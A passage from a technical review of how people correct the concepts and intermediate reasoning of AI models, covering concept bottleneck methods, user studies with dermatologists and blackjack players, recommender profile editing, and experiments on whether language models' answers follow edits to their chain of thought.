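The penalty raised a jointly trained model's accuracy on the bird data from 70.8% to 72.6% and cut a measure of the extra information in its individual concepts from 4.69 to 2.00. The model trained with the method from *Learning to Receive Help* had the most extra information of the models tested, at 8.74. Adding the penalty reduced this to 6.07 and raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.3%, so a developer can combine the two approaches.

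The effect on corrections is less clear. The paper describes accuracy as rising with every group of concepts corrected, but its summary table puts the average accuracy across all numbers of corrected groups at 64.6% with the penalty and 54.4% without it. Accuracy that starts at 72.6% and only rises can't average 64.6%, so either the table describes a differently trained model or the rise is less steady than the paper suggests. The average is still higher with the penalty, but not when many concepts are bad. When 64 of the 112 bird concepts were replaced by random ones, the average was 29.3% with the penalty and 32.1% without it.

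### Making an existing network respond

A hospital may already have an accurate classifier that was never built around concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how to correct one anyway, using a small set of cases with concept labels. They train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's activations, which are the numbers in one of its middle layers. When a doctor enters concept values c′, a program looks for new activations z′ that minimize

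λ × (mismatch between the probe's reading of z′ and c′) + distance from z′ to the original activations.

It makes a small change so that the probe's reading agrees with the doctor's. The rest of the network then computes the answer from z′.

The change may have no effect if the network doesn't use the part of the activations that the probe reads. Suppose the probe's score for fluid in the lungs is 2z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are activations. The smallest change that raises this score by 5 adds 2 to z₁ and 1 to z₂. That raises the network's score for disease by 3 if the disease score is z₁ + z₂, but leaves it unchanged if the disease score is z₁ − 2z₂, even though the probe's score now correctly indicates fluid.

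Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the later layers to give accurate answers from edited activations. The earlier layers and the probe stay fixed, so other programs that use those activations aren't affected. In one synthetic test, corrections still had a strong effect when the researchers used only 0.5% of the original labeled set for probing and fine-tuning.

On chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, correcting the original network made no useful difference. After fine-tuning, corrections improved the network's predictions, making them better than a concept bottleneck model's. Even without corrections, the fine-tuned network had an 80.8% chance of ranking a random abnormal film above a random normal one, compared with 78.9% before fine-tuning and 76.5% for the concept bottleneck model.

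The task makes these corrections look more useful than they would be in practice. The model had to predict whether the film showed any finding, and the concepts were the other 13 labels from the radiologist's report, most of them presumably findings. A doctor who marks fluid as present already knows that the film has a finding. The experiment is decent evidence that fine-tuning makes a network respond to concepts, but weak evidence that a doctor would benefit from using the network.

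### Correcting one concept and updating the rest

In a standard bottleneck, a doctor who corrects the spur leaves the narrowing as it was, even if the two usually occur together. Singhi and colleagues add a small network, the *realignment module*, that takes the concept values after each correction and predicts new values for the concepts nobody has corrected. It always keeps the values a person entered. To train it, they simulate a sequence of T corrections and minimize the average error of its concept predictions along the way:

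(1 / (T + 1)) × Σₜ error(u(c̃ₜ), c), for t from 0 to T.

Here u is the module, c̃ₜ the concept values after t corrections and c the true values. (The paper divides by T, which doesn't affect the training result.) Developers can add the module to a finished model and train it with the concept labels they already have.

The module reduced the number of corrections people would need to make:

| Goal | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
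|---|---|---|
| Birds, concept error cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Birds, 93.9% accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
| Animals, concept error cut to a tenth | more than 60 | about 16 |
| Animals, 98% accuracy | 19 | 12 |

Averaged over the whole intervention curve, the gain in bird accuracy was smaller, at about 1.8 percentage points, and the gain on the celebrity faces was about half a point.

The species-level bird labels probably exaggerate the benefit, because a few corrected attributes can identify the species, and the species determines the other attributes. The animal labels are also identical within each class. Labels for individual people vary much more, which may be one reason the gain on faces was small, although that dataset also has only eight concepts.

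The order of corrections also matters. When the simulated user corrected concepts at random, a module trained on random corrections did better than one trained on corrections that began with the most uncertain concepts. The module was also much more useful when its updated values were used to choose the next concept to check. For example, once a correction makes the narrowing nearly certain, the doctor can check something else.

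### A two-concept example

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the relationships between concepts into the model itself. Their model predicts a mean for each concept's raw score and a covariance for each pair of scores, which measures how strongly the two vary together. If a person enters a new score for concept 1, the mean of concept 2 becomes

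mean₂ + (covariance of 1 and 2 / variance of 1) × (entered score − mean₁).

Suppose the mean scores for a knee are −2 for spurs and −1 for narrowing. A score s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so the probabilities are 12% for spurs and 27% for narrowing. The spur score has a variance of 1, and its covariance with the narrowing score is 0.6. When a doctor sees a spur, the system sets the spur score to 2. The mean for narrowing becomes −1 + 0.6 × (2 − (−2)) = 1.4, which raises the probability of narrowing from 27% to 80%.

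Now apply the severity score from the first section, 0.2 + 0.9 × spurs + 1.1 × narrowing. It is 0.60 before the correction. With the spur set to 1, it is 1.40 if the model leaves the narrowing alone and 1.98 if it updates the narrowing. (The real model draws many yes-or-no values for the concepts and averages the resulting answers, but this shortcut is enough to show the effect.)

| What the knee really has | Right grade | Before correction | Correct the spur only | Correct the spur and update the narrowing |
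|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur and narrowing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spur without narrowing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model can't tell these two knees apart, so the update helps only if most knees like this have narrowing. If 80 of 100 do, updating the narrowing gives the right grade for 80, compared with 20 if the model leaves it alone. At a sports clinic where only 30 of 100 do, updating gives the right grade for 30, compared with 70. Updating does worse there even though every correction the doctor made was true, because the model learned the correlation from different patients. A learned correlation also spreads mistakes, so if the doctor wrongly reports a spur, the model becomes wrongly confident about the narrowing too.

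If the doctor notices a bad update to the narrowing, she can undo it by correcting the narrowing herself. Marking the values on the display that the system changed after her correction would help her notice, since she may have looked at the narrowing before it changed.

### How large the update should be

The effect of a correction also depends on the score that the system enters. When a concept is present, a system might enter the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues. If that percentile is 2 for the spur but the model already gives it a score of 3, a doctor who agrees with the model that the spur is present still lowers its score by 1. The formula then lowers the score for narrowing by 0.6.

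To prevent this, Vandenhirtz and colleagues require the entered score to move toward the doctor's answer and stay within a range that is plausible under the model. For a single concept and a 95% range, the score can move by at most 1.96 standard deviations. In the knee example, the probability of narrowing would then rise to 54% instead of 80%. The spur still counts as fully present when the model computes the grade. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report that their method made corrections significantly more effective on synthetic data and photographs.

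Later results don't clearly favor the cautious update. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared it with the simpler method of entering a score close to certainty. The simpler method usually gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for the final answer, while the cautious one often gave more accurate concepts. People act on the final answer, so a developer should test both methods rather than assume that more accurate concepts will improve it.

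A correction can update unnamed, or residual, variables in the same way. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model also learns how the concepts vary with the residual variables, so correcting a concept updates both. This can prevent the harm that a fixed residual channel causes, but only if the model has learned the relevant relationship. In the two-bit example from the previous section, the residual bit marks the detector's mistakes and is equally common in knees with and without spurs. A single correlation between that bit and spurs, learned across all the films, would be zero, so the model would leave the bit at 1 after a correction and still turn right answers into wrong ones.

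### Remembering past corrections

People may have to correct the same mistake many times if the system discards each correction after use. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) add a memory that stores the model's activations for cases it got wrong, along with the corrections people made. When a new case arrives, the system finds the stored mistake with the closest activations and, if the distance is below a threshold, applies its correction automatically. The memory can instead be used to flag the new case for a person to check.

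The researchers filled the memory with simulated corrections and compared it with *fine-tuning* (training the model further). The digit tasks involve classifying a handwritten digit as odd or even.

| Test | Original model | With memory | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with most 9s missing from training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
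| Digits, with misleading colors in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Steinmann and colleagues say the memory performs about as well as fine-tuning except on the colored digits. On the birds, though, its average was 5.6 points lower than fine-tuning's, and its results varied a lot between versions of the test set. The memory's advantage is that the network doesn't need retraining.

The memory improved accuracy on the bird photographs by changing only a few answers, nearly all of which had been wrong. The model had been right on only 5.0% of the photographs where the system reused a correction, and reuse raised this to 88.7%. We can calculate from the overall gain that these were about 5% of all the photographs. Species-level labels probably helped again, because a correction stored for one crow applies to nearly every other crow.

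A larger threshold applies stored corrections to more cases, including some that only look similar. Suppose a small threshold covers 50 X-rays, and the corrections fix 40 answers and spoil 1. A larger threshold covers 450 more X-rays, on which the model was mostly right, and the corrections fix 20 of those answers and spoil 40. The total gain falls from 39 answers to 19.

Steinmann and colleagues choose the largest threshold that doesn't make predictions worse. A developer who applies that rule to overall accuracy, as they suggest, would accept the larger threshold in this example because accuracy is still higher than without the memory. Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on a separate set of cases would avoid the problem. Recording which stored correction changed each answer would also help staff find and delete corrections that keep causing errors.

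### Changing the model for every case

Some errors recur even when the model predicts every concept correctly, because the mistake is in how f uses the concepts. For example, if dermatologists usually placed a ruler beside suspicious lesions in the training photographs, a melanoma model may treat the concept "ruler present" as evidence of melanoma. The model may detect rulers perfectly, so a person has no concept value to correct.

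One remedy is to edit f itself. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model, developers keep a trained network, read concepts from its activations and add a new predictor that computes the answer from those concepts. If that predictor is a weighted sum, a person can look through the weights and set any that make no sense to zero. This *pruning* changes the answer for every later photograph with a ruler.

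Suppose a model calculates the probability of melanoma as 0.10 + 0.40 × streaks + 0.30 × irregular vessels + 0.20 × ruler. A lesion with irregular vessels and a ruler beside it scores 0.60. Pruning the ruler term lowers the score to 0.40, so the model stops calling the lesion melanoma. If the hospital photographs every lesion with a ruler beside it, and 25 of 100 lesions like this are melanoma, pruning raises the number of right answers from 25 to 75. But in a hospital that still uses rulers only for suspicious lesions, 70 of 100 might be melanoma, and pruning would lower the number of right answers from 70 to 30. The person who pruned the term might have looked only at a few harmless lesions that the model had called melanoma.

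Pruning also depends on the person knowing which concepts matter. The false restriction on the robots' knees in effect pruned a concept that did affect the answer, and most of the gain from corrections disappeared. Post-hoc models can also respond poorly to corrections of single cases. In Laguna and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, true corrections helped slightly, made no difference or made the predictions worse.

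Removing a weight doesn't remove information about the ruler that has leaked into other concepts. If the network gives irregular vessels a higher score whenever a ruler is visible, the ruler still affects the answer after pruning. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), which Verghese and colleagues cite in discussing such shortcuts, combines removing concepts with retraining the model. Retraining can change both the weights in f and how the network uses the image. But if the new training photographs still show rulers mostly beside melanomas, the model can learn the same shortcut through another concept. Developers would need to add photographs of harmless lesions with rulers and melanomas without them, or give such photographs more weight in training.

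The results on colored digits suggest that further training is worth the effort when an error has a systematic cause. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 19.5 points, while the memory raised it by only 6.3. But retraining can also change how the model responds to every other correction, so developers have to measure the fix and spoil rates again. If they retrain the network that produces the activations, they also have to recompute any stored mistakes, because distances before and after retraining aren't comparable.

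## What changes when real people make the corrections

Nearly all experiments on correcting concepts so far have used oracle interventions. When Furby and colleagues let people make the corrections, the concepts mostly became more accurate, but the final answers improved only for a model that had been deliberately trained to make more mistakes.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In one study, 12 clinicians each judged whether ten photographs showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model displayed its diagnosis and its estimates for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each concept had a slider, and moving it immediately updated the model's diagnosis. Half the clinicians also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that a prediction depends on.

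Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 interventions on 32 of the 120 cases. Only 14 of those interventions changed the model's diagnosis. The concepts mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses were about as accurate after one to three interventions as before, and less accurate after four or more.

The participants' own diagnoses hardly differed either. Those who intervened were right in 55 of 70 cases (78.6%), and those who did not were right in 39 of 50 (78.0%). One more mistake by those who intervened would have reversed the order. Together, the participants did better than the model, which was right on 70% of the photographs, but nobody diagnosed the photographs without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

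The other study had 104 blackjack players, mostly university staff and students. Each played one game unaided and 14 with a model that suggested moves. Furby and colleagues counted a move as right if it matched a published strategy guide, whether or not the player won. The model's concepts described the player's hand and the dealer's cards. Half the players had a model whose suggestions were right 98.9% of the time, while the rest had one that was right only 81.3% of the time because it had learned from cards with differently drawn aces and sevens.

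The table shows how often the players chose the right move. In the unaided game, they did so 74.4% of the time.

| What the players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders as well, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders as well, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
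| Sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who used the sliders did better than those who left them alone when the model was inaccurate, but no better or slightly worse when it was accurate. Interventions also maintained or improved the accuracy of the inaccurate model's own suggestions, while the accuracy of the accurate model's suggestions fell slightly and then sharply, although the estimates are very uncertain.

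The break-even ratio from the section on measurement helps explain this. Before interventions help, the fix rate must be about 88 times the spoil rate for a model that is right 98.9% of the time, but only 4.3 times for one that is right 81.3% of the time. The more accurate model also got 99.8% of its concepts right, which left the players almost nothing to correct.

The ratio doesn't explain the skin study, where the model made many mistakes. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model bases its diagnosis on different concepts from the ones doctors use, so the doctors corrected values that had little effect on its diagnosis. The small number of changed diagnoses is consistent with this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly.

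The paper's text and tables disagree in several places, and the tables are more reliable because their counts add up. According to the text, participants in the skin study who had no saliency maps reversed 17.6% of their interventions, and those with maps reversed almost all of theirs, but the table shows 6 of 82 (7%) and 5 of 11 (45%). The text also gives 99.8% and 96.4% as the accuracy of the two blackjack models' moves, but those figures are the accuracy of the concepts.

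One table's summary rows give a score of 83.3% for blackjack players who intervened and 84.7% for those who did not. These two labels are probably swapped, because all four groups of interveners scored above 83.3%. The difference was not statistically significant either way.

### People chose whether to intervene

Both studies compare people who used the sliders with people who chose not to, and the two groups may have differed to begin with. The samples are also very small. In the skin study, two participants together made nearly 60 of the 93 interventions. In the blackjack study, 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, so each figure for slider users in the table is based on about six people.

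People also chose which cases to intervene on. In the skin study, their diagnosis matched the model's initial diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases where they intervened and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues infer that intervening helped people trust the model about as much as they should. But people may have used the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis.

Furby and colleagues decided which blackjack players got sliders, so comparing whole groups avoids this problem. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 91.0% of the time. Those who also had sliders must have averaged between 83.8% and 86.6%, and those with sliders and maps averaged 83.4%. With the inaccurate model, players with sliders and maps did better than those who only saw the concepts. Each group had about 13 players, so this is only a hint that sliders help when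 a model makes many mistakes and distract people when it makes few.

The evidence for displaying concepts is slightly stronger. Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the suggestion (one-tailed p = 0.042), so players may get much of the benefit without intervening.

### Moving a slider to see what happens

People often intervene to learn how a model works. Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as an *error correction* if someone changed a concept only once and left it near 0 or 1. They called every other intervention a *feature adjustment*, whether the person was exploring or unsure. The skin study had 48 corrections and 45 adjustments. In the blackjack study, 11 of the 84 interventions on the accurate model were corrections, compared with 72 of 159 on the inaccurate one.

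The division is rough, because someone may push a slider to the end once out of curiosity. But the timing also suggests that people explored first. Blackjack players intervened less as the games went on, but they kept making about two interventions each time the model had a concept wrong.

Exploration can make interventions look more harmful than they are. Suppose a player holds 11 and the model correctly suggests taking another card. She changes the total to 18 to see what happens, and the model suggests standing, which is correct for 18. Scoring the model at that moment would count this as a right answer turned wrong, although she never believed the total was 18. This may account for part of the accurate model's decline, since 87% of the interventions on it were adjustments. Developers can avoid this problem by scoring only the values that remain when the person submits an answer. A separate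 "what if" mode that restores the model's values afterwards would also help.

Exploration also complicates the evidence on trust. Furby and colleagues counted a person as agreeing with the model if the person's final choice matched any answer the model had shown for that case. Moving a slider can produce more answers, which makes a match more likely. In the skin study, participants who intervened agreed with the model's first diagnosis in 21 of 32 cases and with its last in 21, but with at least one of its diagnoses in 25. In blackjack, however, agreement rose from 46 of 60 for the model's first suggestion to 50 of 60 for its last.

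A person who experiments with a model may also draw the wrong conclusion from what it does. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) studied a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of training photographs. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, accepted or rejected the classifier's guess at the species. Sometimes they saw only a fixed explanation, and at other times they could also choose which patches the classifier used and see its new guess.

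Participants made 1,400 decisions and were right 72.68% of the time with the fixed explanation and 73.57% with steering, not a significant difference. (Furby and colleagues mistakenly swap these two figures.) About half of the model's guesses were wrong, and steering didn't help people catch them. They rejected 59.4% of the wrong guesses with steering and 60.1% without it.

People seem to have taken an unchanged guess as a sign that the classifier was right. When steering left a wrong guess unchanged, they rejected it only 52.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% when steering led the classifier to the right species. These were different photographs, so the ones where the guess didn't change may have been harder. Still, concept sliders carry the same risk. A diagnosis may stay the same when a doctor moves a slider because the evidence is strong or because the model hardly uses that concept,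 and the display looks the same in both cases.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering did little because most birds were clearly visible in the middle of the picture, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image.

### Reviewers who are right 80% of the time

People also enter wrong values, which can reduce the gain from correction. In Skirzyński and colleagues' work with fictional robots, noted earlier, a simulated expert and a language model were each about 80% accurate. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's achieved only 11%, because it could only guess at the robots' knees. The results below are for the standard model with the concepts from the true rule. That model was 84.5% accurate before correction.

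| Who corrects | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The language model made this model less accurate at every level of correction. The 11% average also includes the model with the annotators' concepts, which the language model improved from 77.6% to between 80.3% and 80.7%.

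The expert's corrections helped most when limited to one concept per robot. We can roughly predict that result from the knees alone. The detector gets the knees wrong half the time, and a single true correction per robot raised accuracy by 7.3 points. The expert gets them wrong 20% of the time, which removes three-fifths of the errors and should raise accuracy by about 4.4 points, to 88.9%, close to the measured 88.6%. The language model is no better at knees than the detector, so its corrections should not raise accuracy, and they didn't. Swapping the two reviewers' answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

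After that first correction, supplying the true values of all the other concepts adds only 0.2 points. But an expert who checks every concept replaces readings that were nearly always right with answers that are wrong one time in five. If a detector is 97% accurate on antennae, for example, using the expert's answer instead raises the error rate from 3% to 20%.

When the expert checked everything, accuracy fell for two other designs, from 86.8% to 84.3% for the probabilistic model and from 87.3% to 85.4% for the energy-based model. True corrections raised both to at least 90%. Making a model more responsive to corrections doesn't solve this, because Huang and colleagues found that wrong corrections also hurt a more responsive model more.

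A developer should therefore ask people only about concepts they judge more accurately than the detector, or combine the two answers instead of replacing one with the other. Suppose a detector gives a 95% chance of antennae, and an expert who is right 80% of the time sees none. If their errors are independent, the detector's odds of 19 to 1 in favor combine with the expert's 4 to 1 against to give 4.75 to 1 in favor, or 83%, so the system should still treat the antennae as present. As with the radiologists, though, a person and a model looking at the same picture may not make independent errors.

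The simulation also overestimates how much a real expert would help, because it assumes she is equally accurate on every concept, but the concepts a detector gets wrong are often hard for people too.

### When people aren't sure

A person may be unable to answer, for instance when a branch hides a bird's tail. To let people express this uncertainty, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 crowdworkers to describe two bird photographs each. For each of 28 groups of attributes, such as wing color, the crowdworkers picked the plausible options and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. The researchers then entered these probabilities into models as corrections.

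The human answers corrected some predictions but made others wrong, even when a program that knew the correct species chose which concepts to enter. In separate tests, even small amounts of simulated uncertainty made interventions much less effective. This is partly because developers usually train these models on concepts that are either 0 or 1, which doesn't prepare f for a value such as 0.6. Training with uncertain labels helped the models handle uncertainty, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

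People also tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely attributes and too high for likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Most people's stated confidence was reasonably close to their accuracy, but this was partly because they gave so many easy zeros to rare attributes such as the color purple. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against species averages, which may be wrong for an individual bird.

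Words are harder for a model to use than probabilities. The original bird labelers marked each answer "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues found that the number a system substitutes for "probably" can change accuracy dramatically. How the system divides the remaining doubt also matters. Suppose there are five possible bill shapes, and someone says a bill is probably dagger-shaped. If the system takes "probably" to mean 70% and applies the same doubt to every answer, it enters 0.7 for dagger-shaped and 0.3 for each of the other four. These add up to 1.9, when they should add up to 1. If the person hesitated between only two shapes, the system should enter 0.7, 0.3 and three zeros. Spreading the doubt over every option made corrections substantially less effective, so a developer should ask which alternatives the person has in mind.

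These crowdworkers never saw a model's predictions, and Collins and colleagues deliberately included many photographs that the models got wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that models handle human uncertainty badly, but it doesn't show which concepts people would choose to correct or how often their corrections would be wrong.

### Where editing concepts did help

Editing concepts worked much better in a system that recommends documents. Mysore and colleagues (2023) built LACE, a recommender that describes each user's interests as a list of concepts. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) explains that users can select or deselect concepts in their own profile, which directly changes their recommendations. Furby and colleagues report that the edits improved recommendation accuracy by 20–47% over the original profile.

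The most important difference is probably what the person knows. A user knows her own interests, while the recommender has to infer them from data about her. A dermatologist in the skin study had only the photograph the model had already analyzed, without the patient's history. The user's edit is also true almost by definition, and it bears directly on the outcome, since a document about a topic she has just selected is likely to suit her. A diagnosis, however, depends on how several findings combine, and a model may combine them differently from a doctor.

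No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is an inference. The corrections don't strictly have to draw on self-knowledge, because the physical therapists in the pooled experiments also improved a model's assessments by correcting features of a patient.

*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) also reports that people improved search results by editing a profile. Its evidence is weaker because two computer scientists stood in for the users and worked through 45 queries. They also judged the results, so their edits may have influenced what they counted as a good result.

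Even an accurate edit to a profile helps only if the rest of the system acts on it. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a working recommender in which users can edit a plain-language list of their interests. Randomized tests showed that the effect of adding an interest depended on how the system found candidate items, where it placed them and how it ranked them. If a user adds "woodworking" but the system never retrieves anything about woodworking, it has no woodworking items to rank. The system also gives users' edits lasting priority over the interests it infers, so later profile updates don't undo them.

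## Correcting the reasoning and work of language models

A language model can write its intermediate results in words, so a person can correct them by editing text and isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, as in a concept bottleneck. A doctor using the knee model can't report a cyst if the list has no entry for it, but she could add "there is also a cyst" to a written description.

The drawback of editing text is that the effect is harder to predict. In a bottleneck model, a correction changes one number and a fixed function f computes the answer. With text, a language model takes the place of f, and the effect of a correction depends on what else the model can read. It may still be able to read the original question, which acts as a residual channel, and it may write further steps that undo the edit.

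### Editing a description

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, one model writes several captions for each photograph, a program deletes any class names from them, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The intervention test described in the first section added one phrase from the true class to each caption. Accuracy on the 20 most-confused classes rose from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds, from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers and from 62.3% to 75.2% for everyday objects.

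The test is even easier because the researchers ranked the phrases by how far the classifier's score for the class fell when they deleted each one from captions. They then added the top-ranked phrase for the true class, whether or not the photograph showed that feature. The gain of 12.2 to 13.8 points therefore shows that the classifier responds to the phrases it relies on most. Measuring what people could contribute would require asking people who don't know the class to describe what the caption missed.

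*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of concepts but uses a language model to choose the class. A concept predictor scores the image on each concept, and a program turns every score above 0.5 into words such as "black bill". An ordinary concept bottleneck model supplies a shortlist of classes, and the language model picks one using worked examples and a description of each shortlisted class.

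In one example, the system misidentifies a crested auklet as a rhinoceros auklet. It corrects its answer after a user writes that the eye is white and the bill is orange-red, or after a user mentions a forward-arching feather on the head, which the original concepts don't include.

He and colleagues measured the effect of correcting concepts with dataset labels:

| Test set and model | No correction | All concepts corrected |
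|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary concept bottleneck model | 75.3% | 97.4% |
| Birds, Chat-CBM | 79.8% | 99.8% |
| White blood cells, ordinary concept bottleneck model | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| White blood cells, Chat-CBM | 97.6% | 99.9% |

In the more informative blood-cell result, true corrections slightly hurt the ordinary model, which He and colleagues attribute to leakage, but helped Chat-CBM. Chat-CBM turns scores into words, which discards the difference between 0.75 and 0.95, so its language model can't depend on that difference.

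The labels probably explain much of the bird result. The prompt lists the attributes that most birds of each shortlisted species have, and the labels appear to be the species-level ones discussed earlier. If so, the corrected attribute list for a photograph nearly matches the description of the right species, and the language model only has to find the match.

In other tests, the corrections revealed more about the right answer. On datasets without concept labels, a second language model chose the edits after seeing the true class. Five edits raised accuracy on photographs of textures from 73.4% to 97.7%. In another test, the researchers added the Wikipedia description of the true species, with its name removed, and accuracy on birds rose from 79.7% to 94.5%. A person would already need to know the species to choose the right article.

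The best evidence that text can add missing concepts comes from a test with an incomplete list of attributes. A model trained on 56 of the 112 bird attributes classified 62.0% of photographs correctly, and 80.5% after it received the other 56 as text. An ordinary concept bottleneck model cannot accept attributes it was not trained on. The added values came from labels, so the test shows what information the model can use but not whether people would notice it.

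### Editing a step of reasoning

The steps a language model writes out while solving a problem are called its *chain of thought*. To test whether these steps affect the answer, researchers replace one step with an altered version, delete everything after it and let the model continue to a new answer. They repeat this over many questions and count how often the answer changes.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population do. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

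The effect of such mistakes varied widely by task:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake (average over its position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | about 52% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | about 31% |
| Easy science questions | 96% | 96% | about 7% |

On the science questions, the model could usually answer without reasoning, so editing the reasoning had little effect. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic questions, but mistakes in it still changed almost a third of the answers. A developer therefore can't use how much reasoning improves accuracy to predict whether editing it will work. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

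If a model's answer doesn't change, the model may have corrected the mistake in its reasoning, or it may never have used that step. *RFEval* (2026) tries to separate these cases by counting reasoning as faithful only if inserting contrary reasoning changes either the position the model argues for or its answer, and if the reasoning and answer agree with each other both before and after the insertion. A model can pass if it openly rejects the inserted reasoning, but it fails if it accepts that reasoning and then gives the old answer without explanation.

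An edit can also weaken an answer without changing it. *LIFT* (2025) measures this as

log p(a | q, original reasoning) − log p(a | q, edited reasoning).

If the edit lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 60%, the measure is 0.41, although the model would still give the same answer.

### When the answer should follow but doesn't

Inserting mistakes shows whether a model responds to text, but people mostly want to correct mistakes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of edit on 12 open models, using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true ones. If a teacher changes a mark, the rule therefore determines the only correct grade.

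The models often failed to update their answers after an edit to the intermediate text. On three of the four tasks, Somov and colleagues found that requiring the answer to match this text after the edit as well as before it lowered the share of matching cases by about 18 to 23 percentage points on average. The largest model tested, with 235 billion parameters, had to trace a short computer program line by line and predict the output. Its prediction matched its own trace in 74% of cases before any edit and in 17% after the trace was edited. The program was still in the prompt, and the model could apparently work out the output from it instead of from the edited trace. Greater ability can thus make a model harder to correct through its reasoning.

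Most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that removed one. This is a bad sign for human correction, but part of the difference may be because the researchers could correct only the checklists a model had got wrong, which probably came from harder questions.

The most effective remedy was to make the model pass the checklist to a program that applied the rule, instead of letting the model do the final calculation. The drop in matching then shrank to less than three percentage points for most combinations of model and task. This remedy resembles writing the Sudoku rule into f, and it works only where someone can state the rule.

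Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling an 8-billion-parameter model to treat the checklist as the ultimate truth raised the share of chemistry cases in which its answer matched the checklist both before and after the edit from 52% to 63%. On fact-checking, the same instruction lowered that share from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised the chemistry figure to 73%. On fact-checking, this training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share that matched both times at 29%, so the model became more accurate without becoming easier to correct.

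### Models trained to reason at length

*Reasoning models* write a long draft before they answer, in which they may try several approaches and abandon some. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) changed the conclusion at the end of such drafts and checked whether the final answer followed the new conclusion. The study used six open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so its figures may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

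On difficult science questions, the final answer matched the altered conclusion in only 20% of cases for a model called QwQ and in 46% for the most responsive model. A comparison of two of the models suggests that training affects this rate. They differ only in that one had additional reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The additional training lowered the rate from 41% to 30% on the science questions and from 82% to 50% on simpler factual ones.

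Ignoring these edits was often sensible, since the new conclusion was usually wrong. But the model is given no label to distinguish a researcher's false conclusion from an expert's true one. On the science questions, the answer from one of the larger models followed the new conclusion 17% of the time when it was only stated, and 43% of the time when it came with a plausible argument.

The phrasing of an inserted step also affected how faithfully a model responded to it. Xiong and colleagues inserted misleading steps earlier in the draft, and counted a response as faithful if the model either openly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or adopted the step and changed its conclusion to match. For one type of step, QwQ responded faithfully 40% of the time when the step read like ordinary progress and 69% when it read like a second look at earlier work. A person who corrects a step should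 therefore probably mark it as a revision and explain it, though the study did not test corrections of real errors.

Edited text may also have less effect because the model wouldn't have written it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial edits with *resampling*, in which a program generates many continuations and selects one with the desired content. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. When statements of the model's plan were removed, they tended to reappear, but removing them had large effects when they stayed out. It therefore helps to check whether the model has rewritten a deleted plan a few lines later.

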